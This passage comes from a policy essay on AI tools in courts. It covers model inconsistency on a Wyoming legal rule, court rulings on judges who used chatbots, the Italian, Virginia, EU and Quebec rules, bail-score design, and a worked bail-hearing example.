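It doesn't answer the objection about control, which the results in the table strengthen. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule, perhaps because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. If a Wyoming court had left such cases to GPT-4o and the supplier had switched it to GPT-4.1, the court's decisions would have gone from mostly right to always wrong, even if the supplier wanted nothing from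 the court. A later switch to GPT-5 would have fixed the problem, also without any judge's involvement.

Greater consistency has a similar drawback. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases of rape and violence, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Less variation helps equal treatment because a defendant's sentence depends less on who decides it. But Hendrickx points out that with a shared model, one mistake can affect every case.

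Posner does not think the experiments show that judges can be replaced. In an April 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he named three obstacles to replacing them. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Courts belong to a complicated system of institutions that would be hard to copy. And models learn from published opinions, which record how judges justify their decisions but not always how they reach them.

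The first obstacle also applies to human judges. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Posner makes a better point about close cases, where the law supports either result: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". People can question a judge's values and, in many American states, vote the judge out, but they have no such influence over a model.

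The experiments also leave out the most practical alternative, in which a judge decides first and then asks a model to look for mistakes. A judge who had misread where the woman lived could correct the error, and one who thought the cap unjust would have to address the rule openly. Such a judge would still be human in Satterthwaite's sense and might avoid many of the errors in the table.

### What courts have said

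In Judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling that a health insurer could not charge an autistic boy's family fees for his treatment. Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had asked ChatGPT whether the law exempted autistic children from such fees and had included its answers in the ruling. The Court found no breach of due process, because Padilla had reached and justified the decision before using the chatbot. It held that AI may assist judges but not replace their reasoning, and it told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

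The distinction is sound, but a higher court can rarely verify that a judge observed it, because a judge who consulted the chatbot first and wrote the reasons afterward could produce exactly the same text.

South Africa's *FJL v TGO* began when a wealthy father wanted to move two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, ruled against him and later ordered that the children stay at their private school while he appealed. The father's lawyers listed 11 faulty references in the later judgment, including a case called *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* that does not exist. Both sides agreed that the list was accurate and that the mother's lawyers had not supplied the faulty references.

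All three appeal judges dismissed the father's appeal in July 2026. Two declined to discuss AI because they thought the order was right anyway. The third, Judge Opperman, wrote separately. AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used it. If the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine", Opperman would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to a hearing before a court. Webber Wentzel believes this is the first such statement by a South African judge. The statement doesn't bind other courts, because the result didn't depend on it.

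Opperman reconsidered the children's schooling using real cases and came to the same conclusion as the acting judge. The father still lost, but the judges had considered his arguments, which is what the right is supposed to guarantee. Opperman did not treat the faulty judgment as void, and neither side asked for that. India's Supreme Court had gone further that month, declaring in a passage Opperman quotes that a decision relying on precedents invented by AI is no decision at all, even if they made no difference to the result.

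On the separate matter of discipline, Opperman thought the errors amounted on their face to professional misconduct, which the acting judge would have to answer for before the proper body. The easy response, the High Court of South Africa judgment notes, would be not to reappoint the acting judge, but that would put nothing on the public record and the person could keep practicing law.

In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada considered whether the plaintiff in *Phillips v. Parlade* could sue a state judge who, he claimed, had relied entirely on AI to decide his case. Judges are normally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, but the plaintiff argued that the judge should lose this immunity because a ruling without human thought is not a judicial act. Reason, an American magazine, published the key passages with commentary by Volokh.

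Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case without deciding whether the claim was true. Judges have absolute immunity from civil liability, even for malicious decisions, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. Whether an act is judicial depends partly on whether judges normally do it and whether it concerned a case before them. Issuing a ruling is plainly a judicial act, however the judge reached it.

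The decision does not permit American judges to hand their cases to a chatbot. Volokh points out that a party can still appeal in the state courts, ask a higher court for an order such as a writ of mandamus, which directs a judge to perform a legal duty, or file a disciplinary complaint. Immunity exists largely to protect independence, since judges who feared a lawsuit from every losing party would be under pressure in every case. It is uncomfortable that the same rule protects a judge who has given up that independence, but an exception would let any losing party sue by alleging that AI wrote the ruling.

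Appeals and disciplinary complaints both need evidence, and evidence that a judge relied on AI without checking its work is likely to become harder to find. The father's lawyers in Johannesburg could point to a nonexistent case. But Posner and Saran had GPT-5 write 200 opinions and found no invented material in any of them. If a judge had signed one of those opinions unread, the parties would have had no such evidence to report.

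## Rules and procedures that protect the freedom to deviate

Appeals and disciplinary complaints come too late for a judge who wanted to reject a recommendation but didn't dare, or who didn't notice it was wrong. Lawmakers and courts have begun to regulate the stage before the ruling. Some of their rules determine who decides, which tools judges may use and who chooses those tools. Others, most of them still proposals, change what a judge sees first or what consequences a judge can face for deviating.

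### Reserving the decision to a judge

The simplest rule requires a human judge to decide each case. It stops a government from handing cases to software, for example to clear a backlog.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 took effect on October 10, 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 15 lets courts use AI, but the magistrate must make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, weighing facts and evidence, and issuing orders.

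Galgani (2026) reports in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”* that the original bill was stricter, allowing AI "exclusively" for organizing and simplifying court work and for legal research. Galgani thinks parliament was right to drop that limit, because nobody can reliably separate tasks that support a decision from tasks that are part of it, and because a strict limit would have led judges to hide their use of AI. The AI Justice Atlas' *Italy* still describes the law as limiting AI to auxiliary functions, which fits the original bill better than Galgani's reading of the final law.

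Virginia's rule covers criminal cases from bail to parole. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the responsible judge or official to make each decision and forbids any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The section was still in force in June 2026. It applies to any machine-based system or algorithm that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions, a definition broad enough to include the Public Safety Assessment.

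According to a summary in Plural Policy's *HB 1642* (2025), the bill also barred officials from making a tool's output the "sole basis" of a decision, but the enacted text omits this ban. The omission matters little, because a judge can always name a second factor. The statute lets defendants raise any objection that the law already permits, so it gives them no new right to see a score or its weights.

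The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent "over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools", according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The statute does little to prevent this, since a judge can follow the score in every case and still comply. Kentucky's judges also had the final say, but the recommendation still influenced their decisions.

Reserving the decision for a judge has almost no drawbacks, apart from the false sense of security that Green warns about. It is still worth doing because it would block a proposal to let software set bail overnight, and it gives defendants a clear ground of appeal if they can prove that a machine decided their case.

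### A right to disregard or reverse the output

Even a judge who has the final say may work with software whose weaknesses are hard to see or whose suggestions are awkward to reject. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses this by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse it.

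Most of Article 14 concerns how suppliers build and deliver the software. Courts that use it have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as *Judges-in-the-loop?* explains. These requirements nearly match the conditions for effective freedom to deviate, although they cover time only if "support" includes it.

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists the administration of justice as a high-risk use. According to *Recital 61*, this means tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The European Commission gives examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

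| What the tool does | High-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasons | Apply |
| Picks precedents by analyzing the facts and suggests how they apply | Apply |
| Lists facts in the file that a judge's finished draft doesn't address | Exempt, if it suggests no answers |
| Improves the style of a judge's own text | Exempt |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Don't apply |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialty | Don't apply |

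The last two rows are surprising because the Commission treats both timelines and case assignment as ways of organizing work, though a timeline that leaves out an event can steer a judge, and Poland's trouble began with case assignment. Galgani finds the boundaries thin and uncertain. For example, the rules don't cover a system that only transcribes a hearing, but they may cover one that also picks out the main arguments.

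The Public Safety Assessment, the best-studied bail tool, may also fall outside the Act's rules. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The assessment adds up fixed points, and a supplier could argue that this involves no inference. Virginia's broader definition avoids this problem.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for courts were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by then have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly and brings them under the rules sooner. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than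 two and a half years before Article 14 applied. The regulation also softened a duty to train staff. Suppliers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, and now they have to take measures to support that knowledge.

There is no track record to examine, so the evidence comes from research on human oversight in general. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" and that oversight may become an empty formality. *Judges-in-the-loop?* concludes that oversight is too big a task for individual judges. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) would assign it to dedicated bodies rather than to judges who may lack full control over the systems.

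These criticisms are strongest for faults that can't be detected from a single case. An office with records of 10,000 cases can find that a tool overstates everyone's risk by a tenth, which a judge can't tell from Sam's file. But no office will know that Sam has just found a job, so judges still need the power to reject a recommendation.

Much will depend on how strictly regulators test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a "reject" button, but only an experiment that plants errors in the algorithm's recommendations would show whether judges press it when they should.

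The drawbacks are mostly paperwork and delay, and the EU justified the postponement by saying that the burden had turned out heavier than expected. The EU requires only one overseer for a court tool, but when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

### Bans on certain uses

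The reason for banning some uses entirely is that if people can't reliably resist a bad suggestion, it may be safer for them never to see one.

Quebec's four chief judges took this approach in guidelines released on September 4, 2026. In a joint statement published by the Cour supérieure du Québec (2026), they called judging a profoundly human act that generative AI cannot perform "même en partie" (even in part). The guidelines followed a report in the newspaper La Presse that a Quebec judgment had cited nonexistent cases.

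In its *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the Cour supérieure du Québec tells judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, analyzing facts, assessing credibility, determining the outcome or drafting any part of the reasons. They may consider using it to correct language, build a chronology from facts they have already identified, find information in a specific document, or write strictly descriptive summaries. They have to check everything against the source. The court describes the guidelines as recommendations, although at one point it says that AI "must not" be used for anything that determines an outcome or formulates reasons.

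Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the principle but objects to the form. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he describes the guidelines as "a list of prohibitions and risks" that leaves judges to abstain or to conclude that compliant use is impossible. This is wrong strictly speaking, because the guidelines do list permitted uses, but it is a fair description of their effect. They tell judges not to enter draft judgments, notes on a current case or any legally protected information, and they acknowledge that very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside those categories.

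The permission for summaries has a further problem. The guidelines let AI select material descriptively, by reporting who said what and in which order, but not normatively, by deciding what is relevant. Nobody can cut a 40-page statement to two pages without some view of what matters, so only a summary that left nothing out would clearly comply.

Kyla Lee, a Canadian lawyer, argues in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026) that the limits protect the rule of law, because the Charter guarantees an independent tribunal and an opaque system fits poorly with that guarantee. The courts also had a practical reason for caution, since none of them has its own secure AI tool.

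Other courts have banned narrower or different uses. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, excludes generative AI from judicial decision-making but allows it in supporting roles, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*. Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 prohibits basing judicial decisions on tools that assess people's traits or behavior to predict crime or reoffending. That rule would prohibit much of what American bail courts routinely do. Quebec's guidelines cover only generative AI, so they would not prohibit it.

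Bans are hard to enforce. The chatbot's part in the Chubut conviction was discovered only by accident, and Galgani's prediction that strict limits encourage concealment applies to Quebec as much as to Italy. Bans also prevent uses that could make rulings more accurate. A Quebec judge who asked a model to check a draft for mistakes would break the guidelines, although the European Commission's examples treat nearly the same check as harmless enough to exempt.

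### Judicial control of procurement

The rules so far leave open who picks the software, and so who can influence judges through it.

Brazil gives much of this control to the judiciary. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises the administration of the country's courts, issued Resolution 615. Nine of the council's fifteen members are judges. The resolution sets up a national committee on AI in the courts, sorts tools by risk, and directs judges toward systems their own courts provide.

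In Italy, by contrast, Article 15 makes the Ministry of Justice responsible for certifying, regulating and supervising AI in the courts, according to Galgani. The same law reserves decisions to magistrates but gives part of the government power over the tools they use to make those decisions, which is a concern when the state is prosecuting.

UNESCO warns in *Safeguarding Human Rights and Judicial Independence in the Age of Algorithmic Justice* that relying too heavily on algorithms may undermine judicial independence. Its non-binding 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals advise courts to assess a system's effects on human rights before adopting it. A single court can also set its own conditions for using AI. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* limits a pilot project to tasks identified in advance and rules out automating legal reasoning.

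Courts need to keep checking a tool after choosing it, because suppliers keep updating it. A contract could require notice before any change, and the court could rerun a fixed set of old cases each time. With twenty old cases, a court would have found within an afternoon that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 differ on Wyoming's rule. The contract should also prevent the supplier and the ministry from accessing judges' queries.

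Green would also require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. This seems to conflict with judicial control, since elected officials would be approving what judges use. The conflict would be smaller if the legislature or a public committee decided how much risk justifies supervision or detention, which is a policy question, and judges controlled the software, the tests and the records of its use.

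Arrangements that let judges choose their own tools take judges' time and require expertise that most of them lack. None has yet produced evidence that these judges deviate more wisely from the tools' recommendations.

### Forming a view before seeing the output

Asking judges to write down a provisional view before they see an algorithm's recommendation protects against anchoring. After Denis Modili's magistrate saw "ten months" on a screen, nobody could know what sentence she would have chosen without it.

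*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Ujué Agudo and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged a series of defendants accused of various crimes, with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw the system's assessment before giving their own judgment, and others saw it afterward. Wrong assessments made participants less accurate, more so when they saw the assessment first. The researchers registered the design of the second experiment in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a favorable analysis later.

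The result supports changing the order, but it comes from a simulation. A judge has a real file, two lawyers and a reputation to protect, and so may hold on to a first view more firmly than the participants did. That would help when the tool is wrong and hurt when it is right. The risk of harm is serious for bail, because most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have made better predictions by following the tool's ranking. A procedure that strengthened their first impressions could have made their decisions worse.

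Quebec's guidelines come with an optional checklist that judges can use to check whether they formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it, and whether they are able to set aside any suggestion "sans justification" (without giving a reason). Judges reach these items only after ruling out AI for reasoning and evidence, so the items protect mainly against anchoring by a summary or a chronology.

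The EU AI Act, perhaps by accident, gives suppliers a stronger incentive to build software that judges use only after writing their own draft. A tool that checks a finished draft for overlooked facts can be exempt from the high-risk rules and the paperwork they require, while a tool that writes the first draft can't.

A recorded first view has another advantage, which is that it measures influence directly. Suppose two judges each deviate in 18 of 100 cases. The first judge's notes disagreed with the recommendation in 20 cases before the judge saw it, and the second judge's in 45. If neither moved away from a recommendation they had agreed with, the first judge gave way in two of 20 disagreements and the second in 27 of 45. The deviation rate hides this completely. (Giving way 27 times may still have been wise, and the notes can't settle that.)

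Superiors could use these notes, like records of a judge's chatbot use, to pressure judges, so a court that collects them should seal them and release only pooled figures to researchers. The main drawback is the time the notes take, perhaps half a minute for a bail decision and much longer for a contract dispute. A hurried judge could also write "release" on every note, which would make them useless.

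### Showing a prediction without a recommendation

Kentucky's recommendation influenced judges even when it contained no new information about risk. A court worried about that pressure could show judges the scores without the suggested conditions.

No statute discussed here requires this for bail, although the Public Safety Assessment's backers already want courts to drop recommendations to detain.

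Removing the recommendation makes disagreement less visible and so less risky for the judge. A judge who puts Sam on phone reminders has no recommendation to deviate from, and an election opponent can quote only Sam's score of 5. How the court presents the score then matters more. "55 of 100 people with this score were not arrested again" gives the judge information to weigh, while "high risk" in an orange box is close to a recommendation.

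Giving judges a risk score without a recommendation could hurt defendants. Deleting Kentucky's lenient recommendation, for example, would probably have sent more people to jail. A legislature that wants more lenient bail may reasonably accept some pressure on judges to get it. Judges' decisions would also vary more without the recommendation grid, which gives them at least a common starting point. A score alone isn't neutral either, since it can lead judges to give risk more weight.

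The best compromise is probably to keep advice to release, which shields lenient judges from blame, and drop advice to detain, which exposes them to more blame. This policy favors liberty, so a legislature should adopt it openly instead of leaving the choice to whoever designs the screen judges see.

### Private feedback and the French ban

Judges who deviate seldom find out whether they were right. Angelova and colleagues therefore suggest giving them regular feedback on the people they released. This feedback could end up being used to rank judges, so each judge's figures should go only to that judge.

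The content of feedback reports to judges needs as much care as their confidentiality. Feedback that listed only failures would push judges to jail more people, just as the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after one violent arrest. A fairer report for an average judge there would show that of every 100 defendants, the judge released 83, of whom 70 caused no trouble and 13 missed court or were arrested again. It would also include an estimate of how many of the 17 jailed defendants would have caused no trouble. That number is uncertain, but leaving it out would imply that it was zero.

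In France, Article 33 of the March 2019 justice reform law forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. Violations can lead to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them and to parties shopping for a favorable court.

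Without the ban, a website could rank French judges by how often they rejected an official recommendation, and any politician looking for someone to blame could easily use the ranking against them.

Critics object that Article 33 also protects bad judging from scrutiny. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures suggesting that French judges differed widely in how often they rejected appeals against deportation. A person facing deportation has a strong interest in knowing that the outcome may depend on the judge. The law could also hamper research, because it describes comparing judges' practices. Albright, like Angelova and colleagues, had to know which decisions came from the same judge, even though neither study named any judges.

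The ban restricts the *reuse* of identities, so it seems to leave the court administration free to study judges with its own internal records. If so, it prevents outside scrutiny but still lets superiors use those records to put pressure on judges. Replacing judges' names with codes, and giving approved researchers access to the coded data, would protect judges from public rankings while letting others see how much outcomes depend on the luck of which judge is assigned. Codes wouldn't always hide identities, since people in a town with two judges can usually guess which is which.

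### Shielding deviations from discipline

Keeping statistics on judges' deviations private doesn't help a judge whose superior already has them. The remaining protection is a rule that nobody may discipline a judge, transfer them or pass them over for promotion merely for deviating from an algorithm's recommendation.

Under the Council of Europe's 2010 recommendation on judges, how a judge interprets the law or weighs the evidence should not lead to disciplinary liability, except in cases of malice or gross negligence. The recommendation predates these tools and does not bind states, but rejecting a risk score is plainly part of weighing evidence.

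Protection for judges who deviate must cover more than formal punishment, because a court president can assign an awkward judge to traffic cases without opening a disciplinary file. Rules could therefore keep deviation rates out of decisions on promotion, pay and assignment. A court could still act on other evidence, for example that a judge ignores case files or treats defendants differently by race.

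These protections will keep some poor judges in place. But nobody can reliably identify those judges from figures as imprecise as the ones from the mid-Atlantic city. Private feedback and appeals are slower remedies, but they harm fewer people.

### Sam's bail hearing

Suppose a county with Tuolumne's grid adopts the protections that suit a bail court. Sam, the invented bicycle thief, scores 4 for missed hearings and 5 for new arrests, and the grid recommends level 3 supervision. The scores don't reflect that Sam started a job last month, or that the notice for the hearing Sam missed went to an old address.

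1. **Before any hearing**, the county's judges test the scoring software on old cases, and a public committee sets the grid. The supplier can change neither without notice.
2. **An hour before Sam's hearing**, the defense lawyer receives the completed score sheet. The arithmetic is right and the drug charge really is pending. The lawyer notices that the missed hearing accounts for two of the four points behind the first score. The judge has the police report and the criminal record, but not the scores.
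3. **At the hearing**, the prosecutor asks for regular check-ins because of the pending charge. The lawyer produces a payslip and the misaddressed notice. The judge writes a provisional view: "Release, text reminders, no check-ins. Has job; notice went astray."
4. **The clerk then shows everyone the scores**, with the figures behind them. Of 100 people with Sam's scores, 73 came to court and 55 were not arrested again. The second figure is worse than the judge expected, and both lawyers get a chance to respond.
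5. **The recommendation comes last.** Level 3 includes reminders, a monthly check of criminal records and automated check-ins. The judge adds the record check, which takes up none of Sam's time, but still leaves out the check-ins. Research offers little sign that supervision prevents new arrests, and Sam's attendance problem was an address.
6. **The judge drafts the order**, and only then does a language model compare it with the file. It flags that the order doesn't mention the pending charge. The judge adds a sentence: "The pending charge is noted, but reminders to the correct address meet the risk of a missed hearing." Both sides get a copy.
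7. **Afterward**, the court seals the provisional note and adds the case to its pooled statistics. Months later the judge privately learns how people released on similar terms behaved.

The judge departed slightly from both the provisional view and the recommendation, and had a reason for each. If the lawyer had brought neither the payslip nor the notice, the judge might have written the same first note on instinct. The rearrest rate of 45 in 100 would then have been a good reason to abandon that note and follow the grid.

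All this might add two minutes to a five-minute hearing, or an hour to a day with 30 cases. The court could save time by skipping the scores whenever the judge's first view is release without supervision and the prosecutor doesn't object. If that happened in 12 of the 30 cases, and each of those needed only the 20-second note, the extra time would fall to 40 minutes.

Existing law would guarantee Sam very little of this. Virginia's statute would require a judge to make the decision, and a points table might not qualify as AI under the EU's rules, once they apply. Most of the steps would depend on the county's own rules and its willingness to pay for the extra minutes.

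If police arrest Sam again in March, the court president may not hold the deviation against the judge, but a local newspaper or an election opponent in November still can.
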